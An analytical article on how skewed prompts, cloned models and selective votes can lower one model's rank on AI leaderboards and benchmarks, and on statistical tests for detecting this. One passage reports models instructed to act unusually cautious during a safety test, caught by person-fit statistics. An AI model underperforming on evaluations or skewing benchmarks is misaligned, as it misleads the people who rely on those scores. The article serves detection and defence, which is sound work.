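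Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry and the Borda count give the same ranking when every pair of models is equally likely to be compared. Bradley-Terry fits a curve to pairwise votes, while the Borda count gives a model one point for each rival it beats.

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, give a short proof for arenas. Let each pair of models meet $n$ times, and let $v_{jk}$ be the number of times model $j$ beats model $k$. At the best-fitting ratings, a small change in any one rating no longer improves the fit. Setting the derivative for model $j$ to zero gives

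$$\sum_{k\neq j} v_{jk}=\sum_{k\neq j}\frac{n}{1+e^{\,\xi_k-\xi_j}}.$$

The left side is the number of battles that model $j$ won, and the right side is the number that its rating predicts. If model A has a higher rating than model B, the formula predicts that A does better than B against each of the other models and wins more than half of the battles between A and B. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's, and since the two sides are equal, so is its actual total. Ranking models by rating thus gives the same order as ranking them by total wins, which is the Borda count.

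The proof requires equal numbers of battles. If A meets mostly weak opponents and B mostly strong ones, A can win more often and still get a lower rating, because the fit adjusts for the strength of opponents. It does not adjust for the kind of prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information hidden context, meaning that it affects the votes but is not an input to the fitted model.

If a leaderboard weights all votes equally, each kind of prompt counts in proportion to its number of votes. Suppose the target model wins 35% of its coding battles and 65% of all others, while a rival wins 55% of both. If a fifth of the votes concern coding, the target wins 59% overall and leads. With a coding share of $q$, its overall win rate is $0.65-0.30q$, which falls below the rival's 55% once coding makes up more than a third of the votes. On a leaderboard with 100,000 votes, passing that threshold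 takes just over 20,000 extra coding votes, if the site pairs the models as evenly as before.

Bradley-Terry also ignores how strongly voters prefer an answer. If they slightly prefer the rival's coding answers nine times in ten, it treats those battles as it would if the target's code had failed to run. Someone trying to lower the target's rating therefore needs only a category in which voters reliably find another model a little better. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that averaging how good people find each option can give a very different ranking, but an arena's votes record only which answer won.

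Small changes in the mix of prompts matter because the leading models are so close. Hays and colleagues report that in early 2026 the top model on Arena won only 58% of the time against the model in 20th place. Under the Elo formula, that win rate corresponds to a lead of about 56 points, or roughly 3 points per place.

Like the mean win rate, the Borda count depends on which other models are present. Fleisig and colleagues exploited this by adding up to ten copies of another model, chosen because the favoured model did better against it than rival models did. The copies alone raised some models by as much as 15 places. Combined with skewed prompts, they raised one model by 45 places, though the experiment again reused recorded battles.

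## Who can add prompts, what limits them, and has it happened?

In the experiments above, researchers could copy any battle and set any weight. On a live benchmark, only the people who run it have that much freedom. Arena users, people who contribute questions, and companies that own a benchmark have some of it, and each group faces different checks.

### Arena users

Arena publishes separate rankings for coding and for eight occupational fields, including law and medicine, so a user can see where the target model places low and write prompts in those categories. A regular user could also keep a record of where the target loses, since the site names the models after each vote, but the rankings make this mostly unnecessary.

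The user can't choose which models answer. Arena's April 2026 policy allowed it to select new and leading models more often, so a leading model appears in more of the user's battles. However, Arena's correction for uneven pairings cancels much of the resulting advantage.

Time is a tighter limit, because Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) allows each person only one account and bans automated use of the site. At two minutes per prompt, one person would need about 17 hours to add 500 prompts, the number at which ranks began to move in the experiment by Fleisig and colleagues. On the main text leaderboard, the estimated equivalent is 25,000 prompts, which would take one person more than 800 hours, or 50 volunteers about 17 hours each.

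Arena reserves the right to screen what users submit but does not commit to doing so, and software does most of the review afterwards. Arena limits repeated prompts, discards conversations in which users try to find out a model's name, and since September 2025 has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. None of the filters it describes checks whether a user's prompts disadvantage one model.

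When Arena converts an ordinary chat into a battle, the two competing models continue a conversation that another model began. Arena found that models did better if the earlier answers came from a model by the same organisation, and now corrects for this. Without the correction, a user could have put the target at a disadvantage by starting every chat with a rival developer's model.

### Contributors to question sets

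Humanity's Last Exam took questions from outside experts, who competed for a prize pool of $500,000, according to Epoch AI. Contributors could find out whether the screening models got their questions wrong, and nothing stopped them from privately testing the questions on other models. Scale AI, the data company that built the exam with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, trained reviewers with graduate degrees to score the questions against a standard rubric. Organisers and expert reviewers then chose the final questions.

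A single contributor had little influence. One of the top contributors had 14 questions accepted, and the 12 that were made public are less than 0.5% of the final 2,500. The screening also made it hard to target one model on the panel, since a short-answer question passed only if every model on the panel got it wrong. A contributor could in principle have targeted a model outside the panel.

People outside the project could also influence which questions stayed in the benchmark. Scale AI ran a bounty for error reports until March 2025 and required participants to submit them confidentially. Someone could check only the questions that the target model passes and its rival fails, and report the flawed ones. Every report would be true, but if the organisers removed those questions and nobody checked the others as carefully, the target's score would fall relative to its rival's.

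### Companies that own or fund a benchmark

A company that owns a benchmark can see every prompt and result before publication and can change the test without anyone's approval. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that people had checked, in August 2024. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recounts that OpenAI disowned it in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later, OpenAI audited the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, found about 30% of its tasks broken and withdrew the recommendation. It published the finding without saying which tasks were broken.

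That omission matters because removing prompts can reverse a ranking as easily as adding them. In the earlier 500-prompt example, the target model leads by 20 answers and passes 70 prompts that its rival fails, so removing 21 of those 70 puts the rival ahead. An audit that rejected 30% of the set would remove 150 prompts, and many decisions about what counts as broken are hard to make. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's audit favoured anyone, but outsiders can't check without the list.

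Outsiders can check even less on a private benchmark. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, against 68.5% for its previous model. It gave no results for other developers' models and disclosed nothing about how it built the test. This comparison couldn't lower a competitor's score because it included no competitors, but a company could add them to such a test at any time.

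A funder has less direct influence. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* notes that Meta invested in Scale AI in June 2025, but the exam's questions were already public by then. An investor who arrives after publication can influence only revisions and later tests.

### Maintainers

Maintainers have the widest access to a benchmark. Arena, for example, recently changed two scores on Agent Arena, its leaderboard for longer tasks in which models use tools. The Steerability score used to measure whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. On 30 September 2026, Arena began scoring every turn it could judge. Twelve days later, it replaced a score for recovering from failed commands with one for avoiding failures, and many models moved on the leaderboard.

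Both changes look sensible. Arena explained the first by saying that the newest frontier models need fewer corrections and that the old score did not reflect this advantage, so the maintainers knew roughly which models would gain. Maintainers usually know this when they revise a test that models have already taken.

Arena logs such changes publicly and publishes its ranking code, but outsiders have only part of the data. *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised that, from July 2025, LMArena would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, commits only to sharing "a fraction of the data collected from the platform". Even the earlier promise covered model names and votes but not prompts, so anyone could have recomputed the ranking without noticing that the mix of questions had changed.

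### Why skewed prompts are hard to forbid

Arena bans users from manipulating its rankings and gives false, misleading, excessive, bad-faith and paid votes as examples. It doesn't mention skewed prompts. The general ban may well cover them, but Arena would have to show what the user intended, because the site invites people to ask questions and vote honestly. A Hungarian who asks 500 questions in Hungarian leaves the same record as someone who chose Hungarian to lower a model's rating. A company that paid people to do this would break the rule on paid votes, but Arena could enforce the rule only if someone discovered the payments.

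A second person who reads the two answers will often disagree with a false vote, but will usually agree with a sincere vote on a skewed prompt. Arena's video leaderboards used to count votes from people other than the prompt's author, but since March 2026 only authors can vote. Going back to the old system would help against false votes but not against skewed prompts.

False voters also need to identify the anonymous models before they vote. Fleisig and colleagues point out that someone who skews the prompts can skip this step by choosing a category where the target model is weak. A model that is weak at coding, for example, will lose more than its usual share of coding battles whether or not the voter recognises it.

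Selective voting falls somewhere between the two. A user can vote honestly on some battles and abandon the rest, which makes the set of votes unrepresentative. Fleisig and colleagues recommend that leaderboards stop people from viewing many comparisons without voting.

Submitting extra models to change the ranking, which Fleisig and colleagues call strategic nomination, is easier to police than adding prompts. Only someone with a model to submit can do it, and everyone can see the entries on the leaderboard. Arena now lists only first-party foundation models that are generally available to the public, which rules out many near-identical copies by third parties. Fleisig and colleagues say they know of no existing protection against skewed prompts.

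### Who would gain from it

A high place on Arena is valuable enough to support a large business. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the company raised the money in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion and said its annualised revenue had passed $100 million. In January, according to Reuters, it was valued at $1.7 billion. The revenue comes from a paid evaluation service. Constantin (2026) notes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab uses the leaderboard.

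Arena lists model labs among the customers for these evaluations, so it earns money from companies it also ranks. This gives it mixed incentives. Its evaluations would be worth much less if buyers stopped trusting the rankings, but a large customer may complain about a change that lowers its models' ratings.

For most developers, lowering a competitor's rating is probably less worthwhile than raising their own model's. If the leader drops ten places, the developer responsible shares the benefit with every other model that moves up. The case is stronger for a developer in second place, who gets the top spot. Prompts in a category where a developer's own model is strong and the leader is weak raise one rating and lower the other, so anyone who wanted to harm a competitor could present the effort, even to colleagues, as promoting their own product.

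### Has anyone done it?

There appears to be no documented case of anyone adding prompts to a public benchmark to lower a named model's rating. The Gemini experiment doesn't count, because Google's researchers ran it openly, offline and on their own company's model.

The lack of known cases of someone adding prompts to lower one model's rating is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. A skewed set of honest votes looks like a change in what users ask about, outsiders can't see most of the prompts, and a maintainer can usually give a good reason for choosing a task. But the related cases that did come to light involved developers promoting their own models, which fits the incentives.

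The best-known case is from April 2025, when Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to human voters. Arena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer (Willison, 2025). It released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review and added the downloadable version of the model.

### The dispute over private testing

The fullest public complaint about Arena came the same month, from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They examined two million battles and 243 models. Several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They made three main charges:

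- Some developers tested many versions of a model in private and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.
- Arena drew some developers' models far more often than others. On their busiest days, a Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles, against 3.3% for Reka's. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data.
- Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

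Arena replied that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test models privately, and that it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also disputed several of the numbers.

Both sides are partly right about the policy. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, announced that developers could test unreleased models anonymously and get the results privately. But Arena promised in its reply to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the original wording had left this unclear.

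The sharpest disagreement is about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer who publishes the best of 10 or 20 versions, and reported gains of 50 to 100 Elo points. Arena's organisers object in their technical response, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that this result depends entirely on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the versions vary. They estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and say it shrinks as new votes come in.

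Arena's figure is about right if the versions are identical. With 3,000 votes in even matches, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good versions should score about 14 points too high by luck. Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. That 17-point gap could easily be chance, as Arena says, because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points.

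But developers don't test identical versions. Two different versions of Cohere's Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them, and chance is a less convincing explanation for that gap. Arena reasonably thinks it is good if private testing helps a developer find its best version, but a developer with 27 tries is still more likely to find a version that voters like than a developer with one try.

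Arena has since adopted some of the recommendations. It keeps a public list of retired models and marks a score as preliminary if the votes were cast before the model's release. It has not adopted the recommendations to publish every private result and set a fixed limit on private versions, and it still lets developers withdraw unreleased models.

Singh and colleagues' findings matter here because Arena shares conversation data with developers who privately test unreleased models. A developer with many models on the site therefore learns more about what users ask and where its own models win. If the data include the opponents' names, they would also show where a particular competitor loses. Singh and colleagues do not allege that anyone chose prompts to harm a competitor.

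### Rules for admitting prompts

#### Caps on each contributor

The simplest defence against a hostile contributor is to limit how many prompts one person can supply. Let $c$ be the contributor's share of the final set, $A_{\text{own}}$ the target model's accuracy on that person's prompts and $A_{\text{rest}}$ its accuracy on all the others. The target's overall accuracy is

$$A=(1-c)\,A_{\text{rest}}+c\,A_{\text{own}},$$

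so the contributor changes it by

$$A-A_{\text{rest}}=c\,(A_{\text{own}}-A_{\text{rest}}).$$

Both accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so the change can't exceed $c$. If nobody may supply more than 1% of the prompts, one contributor can move a model's mean accuracy by at most one percentage point. A target that scores 80% on the other prompts still scores at least 79.2% overall, even if it fails every prompt that contributor wrote.

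Suppose the target leads a rival by 4 points, and the contributor's prompts favour the rival by an average margin of 0.8. One contributor at the cap reduces the lead to about 3.2 points. Reversing it would take five contributors working together, or one person posing as five. A cap therefore requires some check on identity. It also requires at least 100 contributors, and it excludes good questions from prolific experts. The top contributor mentioned above wrote mostly about computational game theory, and few other people could have supplied those questions.

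In an arena, 1% is too generous. By the earlier estimates, adding 1,000 prompts to a leaderboard with 100,000 votes would lower the target's rating by about 4 Elo points if it lost every battle on them. That is more than the average gap between neighbouring models at the top of Arena.

#### Duplicates and provenance

Removing duplicates prevents arena users from submitting one damaging prompt over and over. Arena computes a hash of each prompt, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts. It treats the most frequent 0.5% of prompts as overused and keeps only a limited number of samples of each. This removes around 10% of all votes, including many from people who asked a common question in good faith. Reworded prompts normally have different hashes, so this filter doesn't remove them.

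Recording who wrote each prompt makes it harder to contribute anonymously and lets maintainers find a suspicious contributor's other submissions. The Center for AI Safety's *Humanity's Last Exam Dataset Collection Site* lists contributors by name, with the number of questions accepted from each. Experts who want credit may welcome being named, but Arena users who ask about their health or their jobs probably would not. When Arena publishes users' content, it identifies them only by anonymous identifiers.

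#### Random draws and hidden questions

If maintainers collect 5,000 questions and draw 500 at random, they can no longer pick the ones that suit them, provided that others can verify the draw. This requires writing and checking ten times as many questions. But a random draw does little to stop contributors from targeting one model, because if 5% of the pool is aimed at that model, about 5% of the test will be too.

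Hiding questions makes it harder for an outsider to work out which existing prompts lower the target model's rating. The Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* said the organisers would keep a small set of questions private, though their purpose was to catch models that had memorised the public answers. Contributors still know the questions they wrote, and maintainers still see everything. Hiding questions also makes maintainers harder to check, a problem shared by companies' internal benchmarks.

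#### Several screening models and audit trails

If a benchmark accepts only questions that every model in a panel from several developers fails, contributors can't add questions that only one of those models fails. As described earlier, this screening also leads to more wrong answer keys and gives models outside the panel an advantage. Whoever picks the panel still has some influence over the ranking.

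Little besides a public record limits maintainers and owners. Ganhotra argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail" and wants benchmark owners to publish how they reviewed the tasks, what they removed, what they did about leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. Competitors can use an audit trail to find and dispute a biased choice, though it doesn't prevent one.

Experts need time to produce such a record. For example, OpenAI had five engineers review each task it had flagged in SWE-Bench Pro. Publishing the tasks themselves also lets developers train models on them, so full openness conflicts with keeping questions hidden. A maintainer could reduce this conflict by showing the current prompts to an outside auditor and publishing them after retiring them.

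## How can maintainers detect targeted prompts?

When prompts target one model, the outcome matrix shows that model doing far worse on the new prompts than on the old ones, while its rivals do about as well as before. Most of the statistics for finding this pattern come from educational testing, where examiners have long checked whether a question is unfair to some test takers.

### Comparing one model's fall with its rivals'

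Suppose a benchmark has 500 old prompts and 100 new ones. The target model scores 62% on the old prompts and 31% on the new ones, while its rivals average 60% and 55%. The new prompts are slightly harder for everyone, so the maintainer subtracts the rivals' change from the target's:

$$(31-62)-(55-60)=-26.$$

This calculation is called a difference in differences. The target fell 26 points more than its rivals did. If we treat the rivals' averages as exact, the standard error of that figure is

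$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{500}+\frac{0.31\times0.69}{100}}\approx0.051,$$

or 5.1 points, so the excess fall is about five standard errors. Luck alone would almost never produce it.

The rivals' averages aren't exact, because they also depend on which prompts are in the batch. A maintainer can allow for this by computing the target's average margin against all its rivals on each prompt, then comparing the margins on the old and new prompts. Near copies are a bigger problem. If the 100 new prompts are ten questions in ten wordings each, they may carry little more information than ten prompts, and the same fall is then only about 1.8 standard errors.

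Maintainers also don't know which model someone might target, so they have to test every one. With 50 models and no targeting, the chance that at least one shows an excess fall of two standard errors is about 68%, if their results are independent. The usual correction divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of tests. For a 5% chance of any false alarm among 50 models, the cutoff rises to about 3.1 standard errors. Testing all 50 on a new batch every week for a year makes 2,600 tests and raises the cutoff to about 4.1, which the fall in the example still exceeds.

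### Allowing for difficulty

Percentage points can mislead when the target is much stronger than its rivals. Item response theory, the standard statistical model in educational testing, deals with this by giving every test-taker an ability $\theta_m$ and every item (here, a prompt) a difficulty $b_i$:

$$P(m\text{ passes }i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m-b_i)}}.$$

The discrimination $a_i$ controls how sharply prompt $i$ separates strong models from weak ones. Setting every $a_i$ to 1 gives the Rasch model, which has the same curve as Bradley-Terry but compares a model with a prompt instead of a second model.

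If a target scores 90%, its rivals average 50%, and the added prompts are three units harder for everyone, the Rasch model predicts scores of 31% and 5% on the new prompts. The target falls 59 points and its rivals fall 45, so the simple test shows an excess fall of 14 points even though nobody has targeted anything. This happens because the rivals had less room to fall. In the first example, the rivals' drop from 60% to 55% implies that the new prompts are 0.2 units harder. The target should then have scored about 57%, so the added difficulty does not explain its actual score of 31%.

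Researchers already fit such models to AI benchmarks. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) covers 11 of them. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the formula above to eight safety benchmarks and 192 AI models. That is a small sample by the standards of school exams, and small samples make the estimates unstable. When they split the AI models in half, the 25 prompts on one benchmark with the highest estimated discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this to 68%. A leaderboard with 20 models would need such assumptions even more.

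### Checking prompts one at a time

Maintainers can also run a simpler check that needs no fitted model. For each prompt, they correlate the models' results with the models' total scores on all the other prompts. Strong models should pass more often than weak ones, so a correlation that is near zero or negative suggests a faulty prompt. *WirelessBench* (2026), a test about wireless networks, flags prompts with a correlation below 0.15.

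*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) applied this and two related statistics to nine benchmarks. Experts reviewed the flagged questions and found evident flaws in up to 84% of them. The paper also describes how faulty questions hurt one strong model, DeepSeek-R1. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K were invalid, and the model rose from third from last to second after the benchmark was corrected.

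The check is much less reliable for targeted prompts. The table shows the correlation for 20 models with evenly spaced total scores.

| Models that fail the prompt | Correlation with the rest of the test |
|---|---|
| Only the first-placed model | −0.38 |
| Only the tenth-placed model | −0.02 |
| Only the last-placed model | +0.38 |
| The first-placed model and the bottom nine | +0.69 |
| The bottom ten | +0.87 |

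Methods for detecting bad benchmark prompts can flag a prompt that only the leading model fails. If the weaker half of the leaderboard fails it too, it looks like a good, discriminating question, even though it helps the rivals that answer it correctly catch up with the leader. A prompt aimed at the weakest model also goes undetected. These methods look for prompts that are bad for models in general, and *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) explicitly does not try to detect prompts that are unfair to one group.

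### Prompts that are harder for one group

Differential item functioning is the testing profession's name for that kind of unfairness. An item shows it when it is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. In the Rasch model, this adds one term:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\theta_m-b_i+\delta_i\,g_m,$$

where $g_m$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. If $\delta_i$ is zero, the item treats both groups alike. A group can score lower overall without any item showing the effect, because $\theta_m$ already accounts for ability.

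In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for targeted prompts in HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests. They sorted models into three bands by refusal ability and, within each band, compared how often OpenAI models (21 in total) and Anthropic models (11 in total) passed each of 398 prompts. Because running 398 tests could flag some prompts by chance, they simulated 5,000 sets of results with no differences between developers, recorded the largest test statistic in each, and flagged only prompts whose statistic exceeded 95% of those maxima.

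Thirteen prompts passed that cutoff. HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When Stewart and colleagues matched models on their ability within each type, only one prompt remained flagged. So most of the apparent unfairness of individual prompts may come from one developer's models being better at some types than others. But Stewart and colleagues estimated ability within each type from the same prompts they were testing, which can hide a real difference between developers. They don't claim to have ruled one out.

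Comparing new prompts with old ones of the same type helps maintainers tell a change in the mix of types from hand-picked prompts. Suppose the 100 new prompts in the first example are all about coding, and the target scores 31% on them while its rivals score 55%. If the target scored 35% on the old coding prompts and its rivals 56%, the target fell only 3 points more than its rivals did, so the batch has mostly added weight to a known weakness. If the target had scored 60% on the old coding prompts, topic wouldn't explain the fall, and the maintainer should ask how someone chose these questions.

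### When the group is a single model

Unlike a group of 21 models, which has a pass rate on each prompt, a single model either passes or fails, and one failure isn't evidence of targeting. The maintainer therefore has to pool many prompts and estimate one $\delta$ for the whole batch. This is the difference in differences again, on a better scale. In the first example, $\delta$ is about −1.1, so the target's odds of passing a new prompt are about a third of what its ability predicts. The maintainer should estimate ability from the old prompts only, because including the targeted prompts would lower the estimate and hide part of their effect.

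Grouping the target with its developer's other models gives more data, but these models share training methods and fail on the same prompts. Stewart and colleagues warn that these shared failures may inflate the number of flags. Grouping also can't distinguish targeting from a weakness that the whole family shares, or from the penalty on models used for screening.

If the maintainer doesn't know which prompts to suspect, person-fit statistics can search a model's whole record. The commonest, $l_z$, starts from the log-probability of the model's actual results,

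$$\ell=\sum_i\big[x_i\log p_i+(1-x_i)\log(1-p_i)\big],$$

where $x_i$ is 1 for a pass and $p_i$ is the predicted chance of one. It then subtracts the value expected for a model of that ability and divides by the standard deviation. A model that fails many easy prompts while passing hard ones gets a very low value.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by instructing models to be unusually cautious during a safety test. The statistic flagged 90% of runs in which a model was unusually cautious only in its weakest category, but 35% of runs in which it was unusually cautious throughout, because a uniform change looks like a different level of ability. Targeted prompts in a single category should likewise be easier to detect than prompts that put a model at a slight disadvantage across the whole test, though nobody appears to have tried this.

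These figures come with a 10% false alarm rate, which means about five false flags on a board of 50 models. Weak models are falsely flagged disproportionately often. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) reports this for medical benchmarks, where weak models sometimes pass very hard questions. Maintainers also can't take cutoffs from a table of the normal distribution, because $l_z$ doesn't follow the standard normal curve when ability is estimated. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026), a paper on person-fit in exams, restates this result from 2001. Simulated results or the records of other models give a safer cutoff.

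### Recomputing the ranking without some of the data

Maintainers can also check which data the ranking depends on. On a fixed set, the maintainer removes one contributor's prompts at a time and recalculates the scores. In the first example, the target led its rivals' average by 2 points before the addition and trails it by 2.3 points afterwards (56.8% against 59.2%). Suppose one person wrote 40 of the new prompts, and the target passes 2 of them while its rivals pass 22 on average. Without those 40, the target leads again by 60.5% to 59.5%, and its excess fall on the other 60 new prompts is only 1.3 standard errors. The maintainer then knows whose prompts to read first, but has to correct for having checked every contributor.

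Maintainers of an arena can run the same search on individual votes. Huang and colleagues estimate how much the gap between two models would change if each vote counted slightly less. They remove the votes with the largest combined effect, then refit the ratings exactly to check that the order changes. This takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. The search can miss a reversal, but the refit confirms any that it reports. The table gives the number of results they had to remove to change the leader.

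| Ranking, from human votes or game results | Results in total | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In the basketball row, seventeen games decide which team ranks first, most likely because the best teams were closely matched. A fragile ranking is therefore not evidence of manipulation. Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the same calculation to other small changes, including added comparisons, so both maintainers and manipulators can use it.

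The votes that most hurt one model would be suspicious if many of them came from the same source. If a user supplied 1% of all votes but half of the 100 that most hurt one model, the maintainer has a reason to look at the rest of that user's record. The comparison also needs a baseline, because removing any large block of votes changes some models' ranks. When Fleisig and colleagues tested how much each family of models affects the others' ranks, they also removed an equal number of random battles. They found that this accounted for some of the movement but not all of it.

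### Grouping prompts by topic or result

Contributors' names are often missing or useless, so maintainers have to group the prompts by content instead. Language is the easiest label. A language model can label topics, and an embedding model can group questions with similar meanings even if they share no words. For each group, maintainers can check whether its share of the prompts has grown and whether one model does unusually badly on it. These checks would quickly reveal a sudden increase in Hungarian prompts but might miss a modest excess of creative writing.

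It is also possible to group prompts by who passes them. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, placed 1,348 models and 5,761 prompts from BIG-Bench Hard on a single map. Their formula is the Rasch model with a distance subtracted:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\theta_m+\beta_i-\lVert z_m-w_i\rVert,$$

where $\beta_i$ is the prompt's easiness and $z_m$ and $w_i$ are the positions of the model and the prompt. A model does better than its ability suggests on prompts close to it. New prompts that all land far from one model and close to its rivals would deserve a look, whatever their wording.

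The first pattern that maintainers find on such a map may be harmless. On a task about following directions, the prompts formed two clusters, one where the right answer was "No" and one where it was "Yes". On another task with 250 questions, two versions of Mistral 7B differed by only four correct answers, yet one was about 30 points better when the right answer was A and the other about 35 points better when it was C. A new batch with too many questions whose answer is A would therefore unintentionally lower one of these models relative to the other. Maintainers can easily check the balance of the answer key, and it makes sense to do so before suspecting anyone.

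### Testing single users in an arena

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes testing each user's voting record. The site estimates from past votes how likely an honest user is to make each choice, multiplies these probabilities over the user's record, and compares the result with those of simulated honest users. It flags anyone whose record is less probable than 99% of the simulated ones. In simulations, the test caught attackers who always voted for one favoured model and chose at random in other battles, but it missed those who followed the public ranking in the other battles instead. To detect them, the paper proposes publishing slightly wrong ratings, so that votes based on those ratings differ from honest votes. Adding more noise makes the leaderboard less useful to everyone else.

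Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, estimate a reliability for each voter along with the models' ratings. They replace the fixed scale in the Elo formula with a number $\theta_k$ for voter $k$:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_k(R_i-R_j)}}.$$

A negative $\theta_k$ means the voter tends to prefer the lower-rated model. Estimating $\theta_k$ requires many votes from each voter, so the experiment excluded voters with fewer than 50. The data had 33,000 conversations from 13,000 internet addresses, or about 2.5 per address, so most voters must have fallen below that cutoff.

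Both tests look for strange votes, so they can miss someone who skews the prompts but votes sincerely. Suppose a user enters 500 coding prompts on a site that draws evenly from 50 models. The target appears in about 20 of those battles. If it normally loses 40% of the time but loses 60% on coding, it will lose about 12 of them instead of the usual 8. Even a test that looks only at the target's battles needs 14 losses to reach the 1% level, and this user would reach 14 only about one time in four. If ten accounts share the prompts, the target appears about twice in each record. Honest users would see it lose both times 16% of the time, so no test of a single account can detect the skew from so few battles.

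Pooling the accounts by topic makes the signal detectable again, but a pool for code also includes every honest user who asks about code. Even a 1% false alarm rate flags 1,000 of every 100,000 honest users.

### Weakness or targeting?

Someone can hide targeted prompts on a fixed set by mixing them with ordinary ones. If the 100 new prompts from the first example are added with 900 on which the target falls only as much as its rivals, the excess fall over the whole batch shrinks from 26 points to 2.6, or about one standard error. This also weakens the attack, because the same 26 lost answers lower the target's score by 1.7 points on 1,500 prompts, compared with 4.3 points on 600. Spreading the targeted prompts over topics doesn't weaken the attack. With five in each of 20 topics, the excess fall in each topic is only about 1.2 standard errors, although a test of the whole batch would still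 detect it.

An honest addition can produce the same scores as a targeted one. If a maintainer adds coding prompts because users want them, and the target model is bad at coding, the outcome matrix may be identical to the one a saboteur would have produced. No test that uses only the matrix can then tell the two cases apart, because the scores don't record why someone chose a prompt.

Honest changes are also far more common than targeted ones. Suppose that one batch in 200 is targeted, and that a test flags 90% of targeted batches and 5% of honest ones, mostly because some model is weak in the new area. Out of 2,000 batches, the test flags 9 of the 10 targeted ones and about 100 honest ones, so only about 8% of flagged batches are targeted. These numbers are invented, but with so few known cases, the true rate of targeting could easily be lower.

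Even translating a test can change how difficult its questions are. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that an average of 48% of the questions tested in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, after adjusting for the overall shift between languages. For MMLU the figure was 32%. A translated benchmark is therefore not equivalent to the original, and the rating of a model with little training in the new language could fall sharply.

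School examiners have the same trouble even though they have much more data. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) analysed 42,180 questions from American state tests and found that many of the words associated with differential functioning belonged to small topics that the test designers had included on purpose. The paper suggests this may be why expert reviews of flagged questions are so often inconclusive.

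### What to do after a flag

The most informative next step is to collect new prompts of the same kind. The maintainer describes the category, asks people with no connection to the original contributor to write 50 prompts, and runs every model on them. The writers shouldn't see any model's results. If the target again scores about 31%, the weakness is real, and the maintainer only has to decide how much weight the category deserves. If it scores near 57%, the original prompts were selected for the target's failures. With 50 prompts the standard error is about 7 points, so the two outcomes are easy to tell apart. The selection may still have been innocent, for example because the contributor screened questions against the only model they had access to.

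The maintainer can publish separate rankings for the old prompts, the new prompts, and each category. A reader who never writes code can then ignore the coding results. This doesn't require accusing a contributor, and it is worth doing even if the new prompts were submitted honestly.

Holding a change until fresh results arrive protects the targeted model, but maintainers who investigate only when a favoured model's rating falls will let through changes that hurt other models. Maintainers should therefore set the rule for holding changes before they see the results, and apply it to every model on the leaderboard.

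Outsiders could run most of these checks if they had each model's result on each prompt. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that benchmarks should routinely publish these results. If the results were labeled with anonymous prompt numbers, contributor codes and broad topics, outsiders could calculate the difference in differences and repeat the analysis leaving out one contributor at a time, and the questions would stay out of training data. Someone would still have to read the prompts to judge whether they belong in the test.

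## Can the rating rule be made insensitive to added prompts?

Under several rating rules, copied prompts have no effect on ratings, but none of these rules offers the same protection against new prompts that expose a different weakness in the target model.

If a benchmark has two prompts, A and B, and someone adds eight copies of B, equal weighting gives the nine B prompts 90% of the weight in every model's score. A clone-invariant rule keeps their combined weight at 50%, no matter how many copies are added.

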